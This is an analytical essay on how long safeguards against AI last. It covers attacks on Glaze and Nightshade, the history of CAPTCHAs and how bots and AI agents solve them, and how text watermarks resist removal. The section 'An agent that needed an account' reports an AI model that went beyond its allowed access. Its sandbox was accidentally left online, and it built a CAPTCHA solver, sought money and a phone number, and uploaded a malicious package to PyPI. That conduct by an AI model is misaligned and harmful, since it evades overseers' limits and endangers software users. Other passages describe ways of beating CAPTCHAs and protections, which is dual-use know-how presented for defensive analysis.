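The figure may be lower on other material. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Training-Time Image Protection in Diffusion Models*, Martin, Chan and Ma took the patterns that the tools produce, faded them to varying degrees and added them to one clean picture. LightShed detected 94% of the versions made with Nightshade's pattern, 50% of those made with Glaze's, and all of those made with both. These results suggest that Glaze is harder to detect than Nightshade, and that artists who follow the advice to use both tools make their pictures easier to detect, although these aren't detection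 rates for ordinary protected artworks.

In the same experiment, LightShed never detected random noise that the researchers had enlarged to four times its original scale, so protections might be updated to use coarser patterns. *BlurGuard* already uses a related idea to protect photographs from AI editing. It puts little of its pattern into fine detail, which purification tends to destroy, and its protection sometimes became stronger after purification. But a network trained on pictures from before and after BlurGuard was applied would be a harder test than the purification methods already tried, and anyone with the program could train one.

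The makers could restrict the tool to a few trusted artists, which would give attackers fewer examples but leave everyone else without protection. The web version of Glaze is already by invitation only, but the full program is free to download, and Glaze and Nightshade have been downloaded almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge.

For now, a forger can't simply download either attack. LightShed's code is available only on request and only for research, and Kim and Woo withheld theirs because the Glaze team hadn't replied to them. A capable programmer could still build something similar from the published descriptions.

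### How long each version lasted

| Version | Released | First published attack | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glaze 1.1.1 | 10 February 2024 | Hönig and colleagues, June 2024 | 4 months |
| Glaze 2.0 | 15 April 2024 | Hönig and colleagues, June 2024 | 2 months |
| Glaze 2.1 | June 2024 | Kim and Woo, September 2024 | 3 months |
| Nightshade 1.0 | 18 January 2024 | Foerster and colleagues, June 2025 | 17 months |

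Nightshade may have lasted longer only because fewer people tried to break it. If we discount Kim and Woo's survey as too small, Glaze 2.1 could have lasted up to twelve months, until LightShed appeared.

Updates have become rarer. The Glaze Project's *Glaze and Nightshade* lists Glaze 2.2 as the current Windows version, but the only announced change is support for newer graphics cards. Nightshade's download page lists 1.0.2, which fixed a Mac bug in April 2024, as the latest version. The last update that the team described as a response to an attack is still Glaze 2.1, thirty months old in December 2026. The team may have strengthened the tools without announcing it, but there is no public sign of a response to LightShed after eighteen months.

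Meanwhile, attackers have gained tools such as EditorClean that don't need examples from Glaze or its competitors. Zhao and colleagues found that EditorClean also undid Mist's protection against style mimicry.

### One portfolio, several versions

Suppose an illustrator posts two pictures on the first of every month from April 2023 to March 2026, protecting each with the latest version of Glaze available at the time. The portfolio then contains 72 pictures.

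| Version of Glaze | When posted | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Test version | April to June 2023 | 6 |
| 1.0 to 1.1.1 | July 2023 to April 2024 | 20 |
| 2.0 | May and June 2024 | 4 |
| 2.1 or later | July 2024 to March 2026 | 42 |

Suppose also that version 2.1 resists noisy upscaling perfectly. More than half of the portfolio is then safe from that attack, but the forger can sort their saved copies by date and train only on the 30 older ones, which is more than the 18 per artist that Hönig and colleagues needed.

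The team would have had to release version 2.1 before December 2023, six months before the attack became public, to leave a forger with fewer than 18 vulnerable pictures. Even that might not be early enough now, because Kang and colleagues trained their imitations on one artwork at a time. If one artwork is enough, the illustrator's style was exposed from the first upload.

An illustrator who started posting in July 2024 would have had no older copies online for a forger to use, so version 2.1 could have protected the whole portfolio until somebody broke that version too.

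## How long did each kind of CAPTCHA last?

Researchers often beat a new kind of CAPTCHA within a few years, but machines usually took much longer to solve it as well as people did, and many websites kept using it even after that. Websites have been changing these puzzles since the late 1990s. They can replace a broken one for every visitor at once, whereas the makers of Glaze can't update paintings that are already online.

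### Distorted text

The search engine AltaVista used the first CAPTCHA in 1997 to stop programs from submitting web addresses. *Recognizing Objects in Adversarial Clutter* (Mori and Malik, 2003) reports that bots were signing up for thousands of free email accounts every minute before Yahoo adopted EZ-Gimpy, a distorted-word puzzle.

Mori and Malik tried two ways of reading EZ-Gimpy. The first looked for shapes that resembled single letters, then kept only the sequences that spelled a word in the puzzle's dictionary. It read 158 of 191 test images correctly, or 83%. The second matched whole words, which took more computing but raised the success rate to 92%. On Gimpy, a harder puzzle that asks for three of about seven words in a cluttered picture, they succeeded 33% of the time.

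The break was public by November 2002, when *Up to the Challenge* in SIAM News reported it. Manuel Blum, whose group had designed Gimpy, was "grateful" for the scientific progress, but Yahoo's Udi Manber said, "with my Yahoo hat on, there's more work to be done." In 2004, Moy and colleagues raised the success rate on EZ-Gimpy to 99% in *Distortion Estimation Techniques in Solving Visual CAPTCHAs*. Yahoo introduced its next puzzle in August of that year, 21 months after the first break was reported.

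Designers then crowded the letters together. By 2005, software could recognize single letters better than people could, but it had trouble telling where one letter stopped and the next began. Attackers had to write a new program for each design, so a website could gain time by changing the distortion.

Bursztein, Aigrain and colleagues (2014), in *The End is Nigh*, removed most of that advantage. Their program considered many ways to cut a word into pieces, rated how closely each piece resembled a known letter, and looked for the cuts that gave the best overall reading. They trained it on a few hundred examples from each website but otherwise left it unchanged. It solved 51% of eBay's puzzles, 28% of Wikipedia's, 22% of Google's and 5% of Yahoo's. The Chinese search engine Baidu had redesigned its puzzle by 2013, but the program solved 55% of the new puzzles, compared with 39% of the old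 ones.

Designers also had little room left to make the puzzles harder. Bursztein and colleagues tested people and the program on six-letter puzzles at the same eight letter spacings. When the letters were close enough to stop the program almost completely, people solved fewer than 20% of the puzzles.

Google's own researchers did even better. In *Multi-digit Number Recognition from Street View Imagery using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, Goodfellow, Bulatov and colleagues (2013) designed a neural network to read house numbers in street photographs. A similar network, trained on the hardest puzzles from Google's CAPTCHA service, reCAPTCHA, read 99.8% of them correctly. In December 2014 Google conceded, in *Are you a robot?* (2014), that distorted text on its own was "no longer a dependable test". Text puzzles stayed in use, however. In *A simple generic attack on text captchas*, Gao,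 Yan and colleagues (2016) attacked versions from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo, Amazon and others, and solved between 5% and 77% of the puzzles, depending on the version.

### Photo grids

Google's new puzzle showed several photographs and asked the visitor to select all those that matched a clue, such as cats or turkeys. It relied on software having difficulty recognizing objects in photographs. There was already some reason to doubt that this would last. Bursztein and colleagues note that a trained program beat Asirra, an earlier puzzle that asked people to tell cats from dogs, less than a year after Asirra's release.

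The first attack on Google's grids, in *I'm Not a Human* (Sivakorn, Polakis and Keromytis, 2016), solved 70.78% of them, taking 19 seconds per puzzle. Google then made changes that largely defeated the early attacks, but a new program in *An Object Detection based Solver for Google's Image reCAPTCHA v2* (Hossen, Tu and colleagues, 2021) passed 83.25% of the time.

Plesner, Vontobel and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Breaking reCAPTCHAv2*, compared how a bot and a person did on the grids. They trained an image classifier on about 14,000 labeled pictures of the 13 kinds of object that Google used. The classifier's first guess was right only 82% of the time, yet the bot got past reCAPTCHA in all 100 runs of one test. With a real person's browsing history loaded, the bot had to solve 2.71 puzzles on average before Google let it through, compared with 3.50 for a human tester. The difference could be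 due to chance. The comparison is also rough, because it involved only one person, who mostly got a different type of grid than the bot did.

By 2026, attackers no longer had to train their own models. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes a bot that used two free, general-purpose models, a version of CLIP and the object detector OWLv2, on an ordinary laptop. The bot got through 463 of 500 sessions (92.6%), and the successful ones took a median of 57 seconds. Both kinds of model existed by 2023, so the attack was probably possible three years earlier.

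### Logic and game puzzles

As software got better at recognizing objects, companies like Arkose Labs turned to multi-step puzzles, such as rotating an object until it matches another. These puzzles relied on software having trouble combining perception, reasoning and control of a web page. A program that recognized every object on the screen would still fail if it couldn't drag a piece to the right place.

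*Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested people and AI agents on 225 puzzles of 20 kinds, modeled on commercial CAPTCHAs. It left out distorted text and simple image classification because basic models could already solve them. In May 2025, it reported that people solved 93.3% of the puzzles on the first attempt, while the best AI agent, which used OpenAI's o3 model to control a web browser, solved 40%. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each solved 25%, and the other six models solved 20% or less.

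o3 failed some puzzles even though it understood what to do. In one, it knew it had to place a dot at the end of a path but kept clicking near the center of the picture. In another, it had to slide a piece into a gap but couldn't line the piece up precisely. The agents already did well on easier puzzles, and all nine models could solve "Select Animal", which asks for a particular animal among several.

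In early 2026, several of the same researchers reported a retest in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026). Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 solved Select Animal every time and Bingo 80% to 90% of the time. Bingo requires swapping two cells of a grid to complete a line, and only two of the nine models tested in 2025 had solved it.

Liu and colleagues also recorded how an agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 approached Bingo. The agent took a screenshot, wrote out the grid's contents, and looked through possible swaps until it found one that completed a row. Then it clicked the two cells and submitted the answer. Each step is easy to check, which suits an agent of this kind, although Bingo had seemed hard because it takes several steps.

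The Bingo result is more informative than the Select Animal result, because every model in the first test could already solve Select Animal. Nobody had designed Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5.2 to play Bingo, so Bingo is a fairly clear case of obsolescence. But neither result is a new score for all 20 kinds of puzzle, so the retest doesn't show that machines had caught up with people on logic puzzles in general.

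### Did the intervals get shorter?

| Kind of puzzle | What software found hard | In use from | First break | Machines match people | Use to break | Break to match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | Reading warped, crowded letters | 1997 | November 2002 | 2014 | About 5 years | 11–12 years |
| Photo grids | Recognizing objects in photographs | December 2014 | 2016 | 2024 | 1–2 years | About 8 years |
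| Logic and games | Combining several steps on a page | Unclear | May 2025, for general AI agents | Early 2026, for at most two puzzles | Unclear | Less than 1 year |

The last column seems to show machines catching up faster each time, but the figure for logic puzzles depends heavily on the starting date. Bursztein and colleagues mention that by 2014 someone had broken the games of Are You a Human, then the leading provider of game CAPTCHAs. Counting from that break would give more than 11 years and eliminate the apparent trend.

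The time from first use to first break depends just as much on the starting point. Yahoo's puzzle was newer than AltaVista's, so it lasted less than five years. Counting photo puzzles from Asirra instead of Google's grids gives less than a year.

The thresholds also differ. The first breaks in the table had success rates of up to 92% for text, about 71% for photo grids and 40% for logic puzzles. Counting only success rates above 50% would give logic puzzles a later date. "Matching people" means reading letters accurately for text, needing no more puzzles than a person did for photo grids, and solving one or two selected games for logic puzzles.

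The table covers only three kinds of puzzle and uses very different measures for them, so it can't establish that lifetimes are shrinking. There is better evidence that attacks have become easier to build. Mori and Malik had to work out how to find letters in clutter, and Plesner and colleagues needed thousands of labeled pictures. Sivakorn and Gottlieb could give an existing model the name of an object and ask where it was. If this continues, a new puzzle may last only until the next general model can solve it.

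Text puzzles as a group lasted longer than any single design. Yahoo replaced EZ-Gimpy less than two years after it was broken, but new distortions kept text puzzles in use for another decade. Redesigning a puzzle therefore gained websites time as long as attackers had to start again with each design. It gains much less time against a model that can solve old and new designs equally well.

### Why passing half the time is enough

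Liu and colleagues call even a 50% pass rate "a critical failure", although a person would find it frustrating to fail every second puzzle. A bot can simply try again. If it passes each puzzle with probability p, its chance of passing at least once in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A bot that passes 50% of the time on each try has a 12.5% chance (0.5³) of failing three times in a row, so it gets through 87.5% of the time with three tries and 97% with five. People gain less from extra tries because they rarely need them. Someone who passes 93.3% of the time on the first try will almost always pass within three, so the gap between person and bot shrinks from 43 percentage points to about 12.

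A website that allowed only one try would turn away about one person in fifteen. It might not stop the bot either, since the bot can return as a new visitor and needs only two visits on average for each success.

Programs with much lower success rates can be a problem too. Bursztein and colleagues consider a puzzle insecure if a program solves more than 1% of attempts. At Yahoo, where bots were opening thousands of accounts a minute, a program with that success rate could have opened tens of accounts a minute.

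The formula assumes that each try is independent, which isn't quite true. OWLv2 failed on all 24 pictures of crosswalks in Sivakorn and Gottlieb's collection, so another crosswalk wouldn't help. But Google usually switches to another object, and a bot can request a switch. Plesner and colleagues' bot skipped any large picture with one of the four kinds of object it couldn't outline.

Sivakorn and Gottlieb's models gave a completely correct answer to only 58% of the grids of separate photographs and 43.5% of those made from one large picture. Yet their bot got through 92.6% of sessions, with up to 20 puzzles allowed in each. Retries explain only part of the gap. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if even one square was wrong, while Google seems to accept some near misses, such as selecting the rider as well when the clue is "motorcycles".

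### Why websites kept using broken puzzles

A published attack does not always make a bot operator's work cheaper. Bursztein and colleagues said that reproducing their program would cost more than paying people to solve the puzzles, as bot operators could already do. The bot forwards the picture to a solving service, a worker sends back the answer, and the bot submits it. Workers can solve any puzzle that ordinary visitors can, however hard it is for AI.

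For some time, general AI models cost more than these services. Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite a 2025 agent called Halligan that solved 60.7% of puzzles across 26 kinds, at 2.4 cents per attempt. That is about 40 dollars per thousand solved puzzles, while 2Captcha charged at most 2.99 dollars per thousand for Google's. They also gave Claude Sonnet 5 written instructions for solving the grids, with no code for recognizing the pictures. It solved 95.5% of the grids of separate photographs, at an average of 15 cents each. These took it an average of 38 seconds and the large pictures 84, and some live sessions expired before it could finish.

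The free models solve a grid in less than a second and cost almost nothing to run, so a bot operator may no longer need to pay a service to solve CAPTCHAs. Sivakorn and Gottlieb withheld the program that carries out the full attack, so anyone who wants to copy it would have to do some of the work themselves, but an AI assistant might help them write it, as one helped Sivakorn and Gottlieb.

Google had also stopped relying on the puzzle alone. In 2013 it began to analyze how visitors behaved before, during and after the test. In 2014 it introduced a checkbox that let most people through with one click and gave a puzzle only to visitors who looked suspicious. In one week, more than 60% of the WordPress traffic that went through reCAPTCHA skipped the puzzle.

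Plesner and colleagues found signs of this hidden scoring when they changed the bot's behavior but not its ability to recognize pictures. When the bot never moved the mouse, it had to solve an average of 19 puzzles. Moving the mouse along natural-looking curves reduced the average to 8, and adding a real person's cookies and browsing history reduced it to fewer than 3. The bot also had to change its internet address between runs, because when it kept the same one, Google let it through 20 times and then gave it about 200 puzzles in a row until the researchers stopped the test.

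Better image recognition doesn't help a bot imitate an ordinary visitor, so hidden scores can remain useful after AI has learned to solve the puzzle. But they can't completely replace puzzles, because a bot can borrow someone's browsing history, as this one did, and a real person with a new computer may have no history to show. Websites therefore often keep a puzzle for visitors with low scores, and a bot that fails the hidden check may still get in by solving it. More than a quarter of the million most popular websites still use CAPTCHAs, according to figures that Sivakorn and Gottlieb cite, and 94% of those use visual puzzles.

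## Can new CAPTCHAs restore the gap between people and AI agents?

When bots learn to solve a website's puzzle, the owner can switch to a new kind if someone has found another task that people can do and AI agents can't. Researchers found several such tasks in 2026. But other researchers showed that a small model can learn 20 kinds of puzzle from a few hundred examples of each, so a new design may not stop bots for long.

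### What agents still got wrong

After models learned to solve logic puzzles such as Bingo, Liu and colleagues designed 27 new families of puzzle, which they published in February 2026 as Next-Gen CAPTCHAs. They built them around five things that AI agents did badly:

- working out the structure of a scene from shadows, reflections or overlapping layers
- combining information that appears over several moments, such as a shape that only its movement reveals
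- counting exactly, where missing a single hole changes the answer
- keeping track of intermediate steps, as in a puzzle about folding a box
- turning a correct decision into the right mouse action, such as dragging a jigsaw piece into place

For 25 of the 27 families, a program generates each puzzle together with its answer, so a website can show every visitor a new puzzle.

People solved 98.8% of the puzzles on the first attempt, in an average of 31 seconds. GPT-5.2 did best of the six AI models, solving 5.9%, and the other five solved between 0.9% and 3.2%. Longer reasoning helped only a little. Gemini 3 Flash improved from 0.6% with minimal reasoning to 3.2% with the most. Some of the failures had little to do with reasoning. In one jigsaw, the agent clicked "Submit" at its sixth step without having dragged a single piece.

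The researchers kept a puzzle family only if Gemini 3 Flash solved less than 30% of a trial set and people solved more than 90%. That selection partly explains Gemini 3 Flash's low score, but models from four other companies also did badly, so the puzzles don't just exploit a weakness of one model. Still, the puzzles were selected for what models couldn't do in late 2025, whether or not those tasks are fundamentally hard for AI.

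*Invisible in Space, Visible in Time* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) introduced the Motion Vision CAPTCHA, a three-second looping video of dots. In one version, the dots that form four characters drift one way while the background dots drift the other way. A single frame looks like noise, but people can read the characters once the dots move because human vision groups things that move together. Other versions hide a rotating object or a person performing an action. The visitor chooses the answer from six options.

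People chose correctly 99.6% of the time. Of ten models connected to a browser through the same agent program, GPT-5.4 scored highest at 16.8%, about what it would get by guessing. With its built-in tools for using a computer, it scored 20.8%.

When the researchers removed the background dots and changed nothing else, Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 13.8% to 68.0%, and seven of the ten models read at least 96% of the characters. The models could therefore use the page and recognize the characters, but couldn't separate them from a moving background. Slow screenshots weren't the main problem. When the researchers gave the models ten frames per second directly, without a browser, the best score was still only 20.9%.

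### Is a low score low enough?

Even a success rate of a few percent can be too high for a CAPTCHA to be secure. Five of the six models scored above Bursztein and colleagues' 1% threshold, so by that standard Next-Gen CAPTCHAs were already insecure when they came out.

Liu and colleagues reply that attacking their puzzles would be "financially ruinous". This is true of GPT-5.2. Judging by its detailed scores, it solved 8 of 135 puzzles in a test that cost $3,122, or about $390 per solved puzzle. But Gemini 3 Flash solved 14 of 519 for $6.50, or about 46 cents per solved puzzle. That is still far more than a commercial solving service charges for Google's puzzles, but it wouldn't deter someone who wants one valuable account.

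Limits on time and failed attempts would probably be a bigger obstacle to AI agents than the cost. Gemini 3 Flash needed about 37 attempts for each success, and a website could block a visitor long before that. Models set to reason at length took 16 to 77 minutes on some puzzles, so a limit of a few minutes would have stopped them, at least until faster models came out. Bot operators could still pay people to solve the puzzles, although a puzzle that takes a worker 31 seconds would cost more than an ordinary one.

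The averages also hide weak spots. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in almost every puzzle family but solved three of the five puzzles it tried in one jigsaw family. If a website let visitors ask for a different puzzle, a bot could keep asking until it got one from that family. The website's owner could remove that family, but would have to notice the problem first.

The motion puzzles have a different weakness, since a bot that picks at random is right one time in six. Requiring three correct answers in a row fixes this. A guessing bot would then pass about 0.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 at its best only 0.9%, while people would still pass almost 99% of the time.

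Repetition would help much less against software written for this particular puzzle. Programs that estimate which way each part of a video is moving have existed for decades. If one of them could separate the two layers of dots, most current models could probably then read the characters. The main experiments test general agents that use a browser and don't include such an attack. The researchers say they measured a gap in current agents and are not claiming "permanent machine incapability".

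### How quickly practice helps

Training a model on a puzzle is another form of adaptive attack, and it can be very effective. In *CaptchaArena* (September 2026), Zhang, Fan and colleagues described a collection of 50,000 puzzles of 20 kinds, most of them familiar from earlier tests, including Bingo. They trained a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards, on 12,000 of these puzzles, 600 of each kind. The share of puzzles it solved on the first attempt rose from 11.4% to 70.5%.

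The researchers then added reinforcement learning, which trains the model on its own attempts by rewarding the better ones. This raised the score only slightly, to 71.7%. People scored 94.1% on the same 4,000 test puzzles. Without this training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 scored between 49.4% and 69.2%. With five attempts per puzzle, the small model solved 86.0% even before the reinforcement learning.

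Much of the improvement came from learning to submit an answer, which the model did on only 20.5% of the puzzles before training and 96.8% after. Before training, it solved an average of 56.6% of the puzzles in the four kinds that submit automatically, but no more than 0.5% in any of the 16 kinds that require a click to submit. The researchers did not change the part of the model that processes images, so the gain had to come from what the model did with the processed images.

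This is a bad sign for puzzles that rely on agents using web pages clumsily. An agent that skips dragging a jigsaw piece has much the same problem as one that skips submitting its answer, and a few hundred training examples might fix both. Training may not help as much with moving-dot puzzles, because the models failed to perceive the answer at all.

A program that generates unlimited puzzles prevents bots from memorizing answers, as Liu and colleagues point out, but it can also help attackers train them. Zhang and colleagues' method depends on such a supply. For each puzzle, their software carried out the known solution in a browser and took a screenshot before every action, and another AI model wrote an explanation of each step. A website can keep its generator private, but a programmer who has seen enough of the puzzles could write a similar generator, much as anyone with a copy of Glaze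 can produce training examples for an attack on it.

Inventing a different kind of puzzle should set attackers back further than producing more of the same kind. The small model was tested only on kinds of puzzles it had practiced, and its makers say that training in an earlier project, ReCAP, made models worse at some kinds they hadn't seen. However, reinforcement learning improved the small model's scores on two outside sets of puzzles, so some of the skill carries over.

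### Changing the pictures every month

A cheaper way to renew a puzzle is to keep its format and alter the pictures. For instance, a website could add protective perturbations to its photo grids. Salman and Bicakci (2026), in *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era*, tested this against a solver that keeps learning. (This is not the Salman who led the work on PhotoGuard.)

Their solver combines two models. A fast classifier, the one Plesner and colleagues trained on Google's grids, handles the easy pictures in about 4 milliseconds each. When it isn't confident, the solver passes the picture to a general model that takes about 225 milliseconds. The general model's answers then become training examples for the classifier. The classifier had never seen taxis, but after learning from just ten pictures this way, about two puzzles' worth, the solver recognized them 96% of the time. Boats were harder because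 they look so different from one another, and the solver recognized only 48% of them after six pictures.

Perturbations computed against the fast classifier cut its accuracy from 83% to zero. But they transferred poorly to the general model, which still got 75% of the altered pictures right. After training on the general model's answers, the fast classifier recovered to 65%. Training on correct labels would have brought it back to 71%, so the attacker lost little accuracy by not having a person label the pictures. In a simulation of one year, the website computed new perturbations every month, and the solver recovered every time.

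A real website might do better by also computing perturbations against the general model, though the attacker could then switch to another one. Showing nine pictures in a grid might also help, since a solver that recognizes 65% of single pictures would get all nine right only about 2% of the time if its errors were independent. But each picture in a live grid is easier to classify than in this test, because the solver only has to tell buses from everything else, for example, instead of choosing among many kinds of object. Still, the result suggests that website owners gain little from monthly updates if the task stays the same.

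### How quickly general progress helps

A gap can also close without anyone training a model on the puzzle. ARC-AGI-3 is a reasoning test, not a CAPTCHA, but it is a useful comparison. Players have to work out the rules of small interactive games. When the test came out in March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *ARC-AGI-3* that people could solve all of the games and that leading AI models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

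The standard setup may be a fairer test of general ability, but the adapted setup is more relevant to a website because attackers can adapt theirs as much as they like. So a gap at least as wide as the one Liu and colleagues measured disappeared in eight months. They tested GPT-5.2 and other models of that generation, so their scores are a poor guide to how GPT-6.2 Astra would do on the same puzzles.

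The comparison with ARC-AGI-3 is imperfect because AI companies compete openly on that benchmark, whereas a high score on CAPTCHAs is not much of a selling point. An agent also has to solve a CAPTCHA before the page expires, so a model that eventually finds the answer might still fail. Progress on Next-Gen CAPTCHAs could therefore be slower, but assuming that it will take years would be risky.

### Checking how the visitor solves the puzzle

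A website can also check how a visitor reached the right answer. In *HLL* (short for "Humanity's Last Line of Verification"), Song, Su and colleagues (June 2026) tested agents on ten kinds of puzzle similar to those that websites already use, such as distorted text, sliders and jigsaws. They then retested the agents on eight of these kinds, using software that recorded clicks, drags and other changes to the page. The software rejected a correct answer if these actions didn't fit the way someone should solve the puzzle. The table shows the three best of the eight models tested.

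| Model | Clean page, ten kinds | Cluttered page, ten kinds | Clean page, eight kinds | Process checked, eight kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.0% | 79.2% | 88.0% | 23.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 65.8% | 71.3% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 65.8% | 26.3% |

Surrounding the puzzle with distracting content affected these models only modestly. The process check affected them much more, especially Claude Opus 4.6, which put the slider in the right place 98% of the time but passed the check on only 10% of attempts. Agents don't always fail the check, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 90% of the puzzles that involve rearranging a board even with the check in place.

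The main results include no scores for people. A check that rejects most agents isn't much use if it also rejects many human visitors, and some visitors can't produce a smooth drag because they use a keyboard or have a tremor. Harder versions of five puzzles cut Claude Opus 4.6's score to 62.0%, but without human scores for those versions either, we can't tell whether the changes widen the gap or just make the puzzles harder for everyone.

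The process check also exploits a weakness of current AI agents, and it may not stay effective for long. Nobody had trained these agents to move a mouse convincingly. Plesner and colleagues' bot already imitated natural mouse movements with a simple program, without any advance in AI. Salman and Bicakci's solver works from screenshots and sends mouse and keyboard events through the operating system, so it leaves none of the traces of browser automation that anti-bot systems routinely look for.

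### An agent that needed an account

An agent that fails a puzzle in a test gets a zero, but one on the open internet may keep trying for hours, as Claude Mythos 5 did in an incident Anthropic described in September 2026. The model was taking part in a cybersecurity exercise and should have had no internet access, but a configuration mistake left it connected. It set out to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, but it needed an account, and the sign-up page had a CAPTCHA.

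Slashdot's *Anthropic Reveals Rogue AI Agents Hate CAPTCHAs* (2026), which quotes a TechCrunch article, reports that pages 45 to 140 of the model's transcript describe its attempts to build a CAPTCHA solver. The model passed the CAPTCHA, but had to log in again and got stuck on pages 480 to 505. It eventually passed again and uploaded the package to PyPI, after about 150 pages of reasoning about the problem. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

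It is hard to say how much of the delay the CAPTCHA caused. The stretches that Slashdot quotes come to at most about 270 of the transcript's 1,022 pages, or roughly a quarter. But Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic виявляє, що шахрайські агенти ШІ ненавидять CAPTCHA*, a Ukrainian version of the same story, says that the model spent most of its reasoning on this obstacle. In Anthropic's own timeline, which counts actions instead of pages, about 475 of the 1,881 actions fall in periods when the model was mainly trying email providers or looking for a phone number, which it needed to register an email address. The CAPTCHA was clearly a major obstacle, but the model would have lost a lot of time even without it.

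According to InternetUA's *Небезпечна помилка Anthropic* (2026), the model learned to choose the right pictures but kept getting rejected because it reasoned for more than two minutes, by which time its security token had expired. It succeeded after it sped up. The time limit therefore accounted for much of the difficulty, and a faster model that was no better at recognizing pictures might have passed much sooner.

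In *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?*, Schneier (2026) contrasts this episode with unofficial reports that GPT-6 Astra had solved all 48 levels of "I'm Not a Robot", an online game based on CAPTCHAs. He concludes that "it's hard to know what to believe right now". The two accounts are easier to reconcile if we consider what the website needs. A puzzle that delays each sign-up by several hours can still protect a site from an operator who wants ten thousand accounts, but not from an agent that needs only one and can spend all day getting it.

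### Checks on behavior, devices and identity

Claude Mythos 5 never got a phone number and eventually used a disposable email address from a provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. The phone requirement stopped the model at the providers that imposed it, but the CAPTCHA did not. This may be because a phone number costs money and getting one doesn't depend on what AI can see or work out. But the model looked for money to buy a number, and an operator with a budget could have given it one.

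Google's reCAPTCHA v3 lets a website drop the puzzle and rely only on the hidden behavior score. Salman and Bicakci note that websites still often prefer version 2, which uses photo grids, because it's easy to add and makes the check visible.

Hidden checks are much more convenient for visitors. The United Nations University article *CAPTCHAs losing ground to AI* cites a sign-up form where the share of visitors who completed it rose from 48% to 64% after invisible spam detection replaced the CAPTCHA. This is only one form, and some of the extra sign-ups could have been bots that the CAPTCHA would have blocked. But if most of them were people, the CAPTCHA had been deterring about a quarter of the people who would otherwise have signed up.

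This convenience reduces visitors' privacy. UNU reports that reCAPTCHA collects information such as people's browsing history. People who delete their cookies to avoid this can look more like bots.

A device check needs less personal information. Apple introduced Private Access Tokens in 2022, and the internet companies Cloudflare and Fastly accept them in place of a puzzle. Apple confirms that a visitor is using a genuine device, and the website receives a token that doesn't reveal who the visitor is. Better image recognition doesn't help a bot forge a token. But someone with an old computer or an unusual operating system may not be able to get a token, and a bot operator can buy real phones to get them.

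Device checks also don't show who is using the device. If someone asks an AI agent on their own laptop to buy concert tickets, the agent uses a genuine device with a real browsing history and perhaps a valid phone number. A website can still use these checks to limit how many accounts or tickets each device gets, which may be all it needs, but it needs a stronger check to be sure that a person is present.

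World, a company co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman, offers a stronger check by scanning people's irises to certify that each user is a unique human being. This doesn't depend on any task that is hard for AI, but it requires people to trust a company with a scan of their eyes. In March 2024, Spain's data protection agency ordered World to stop collecting such data there. A verified person can also let an agent take over afterward.

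Puzzles still have the advantage that almost anyone can attempt one without a particular phone or an identity document. But Liu and colleagues acknowledge that CAPTCHAs can be especially difficult for people with disabilities, and a blind visitor can't use a puzzle made of moving dots. The website has to offer that visitor an alternative, such as an audio puzzle, and a bot can ask for it too. If the bot can solve the alternative, it can get in even when the new puzzle would have stopped it.

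## Does a secret key let watermarks outlast better models?

Watermarks can rely on a secret key, unlike CAPTCHAs and protected paintings. The company that runs an AI model uses the key to place a hidden pattern in the model's output, and people without the key don't know where to look for the pattern. Watermarks are therefore a good test of whether a safeguard can last if it relies on a secret.

The key protects a watermark much better against forgery than against removal. *SynthID-Image* (2025), a paper on Google's watermark for AI-generated pictures, distinguishes the two attacks. A forger puts the mark on a picture that Google's model didn't make, perhaps to blame Google for it. This is hard without the key because the forger has to produce the right pattern. A remover gets rid of the mark so that an AI picture can pass as a real one. This only requires a picture that lacks the pattern,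 as almost all pictures do.

### A watermark made of word choices

*A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a mark in ordinary text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities.

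Before the model draws each token, the watermarking program hashes the previous token into a random-looking number. It uses that number to split the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a fixed share γ of the vocabulary, and a red list. It then adds a small bonus to the score of every green token. This makes the model tend to pick a green word when several would do equally well, but changes almost nothing when only one word fits, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

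The detector doesn't need the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

where T is the number of tokens and G the number of green ones. Someone who doesn't know the lists will use about γT green tokens, and z measures how many standard deviations a text is above that. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a threshold of 4, which an ordinary text exceeds by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

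In a text of 200 words with γ at 0.25, treating each word as one token, a human writer would use about 50 green words. If the text has 100, z is 50/6.12, or 8.2, and the text almost certainly came from the marked model. If another model then paraphrases the text and only 60 green words are left, z falls to 1.6. About one human text in twenty scores at least that high, so a threshold low enough to catch the paraphrase would falsely accuse too many people.

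Watermarks are easier to detect in longer texts. If 30% of the words stayed green, as in this paraphrase, z would reach 4 at 1,200 words. But if the paraphrase reduced the share to 25%, the watermark would be undetectable at any length.

### What the key adds

In the simplest version, anyone who knows the hash function can rebuild the lists. A company can mix a secret key into the hash so that only its own detector can rebuild them. Kirchenbauer and colleagues imagine a text of 1,000 tokens, all green, with half the vocabulary on the green list. An attacker who knows the lists changes 200 tokens. Each change can turn two tokens red, because the changed token also determines the list for the next one. This lowers z to 6.3, which is still above the threshold. An attacker without the key would turn only about half as many tokens red, and z would still be 19.

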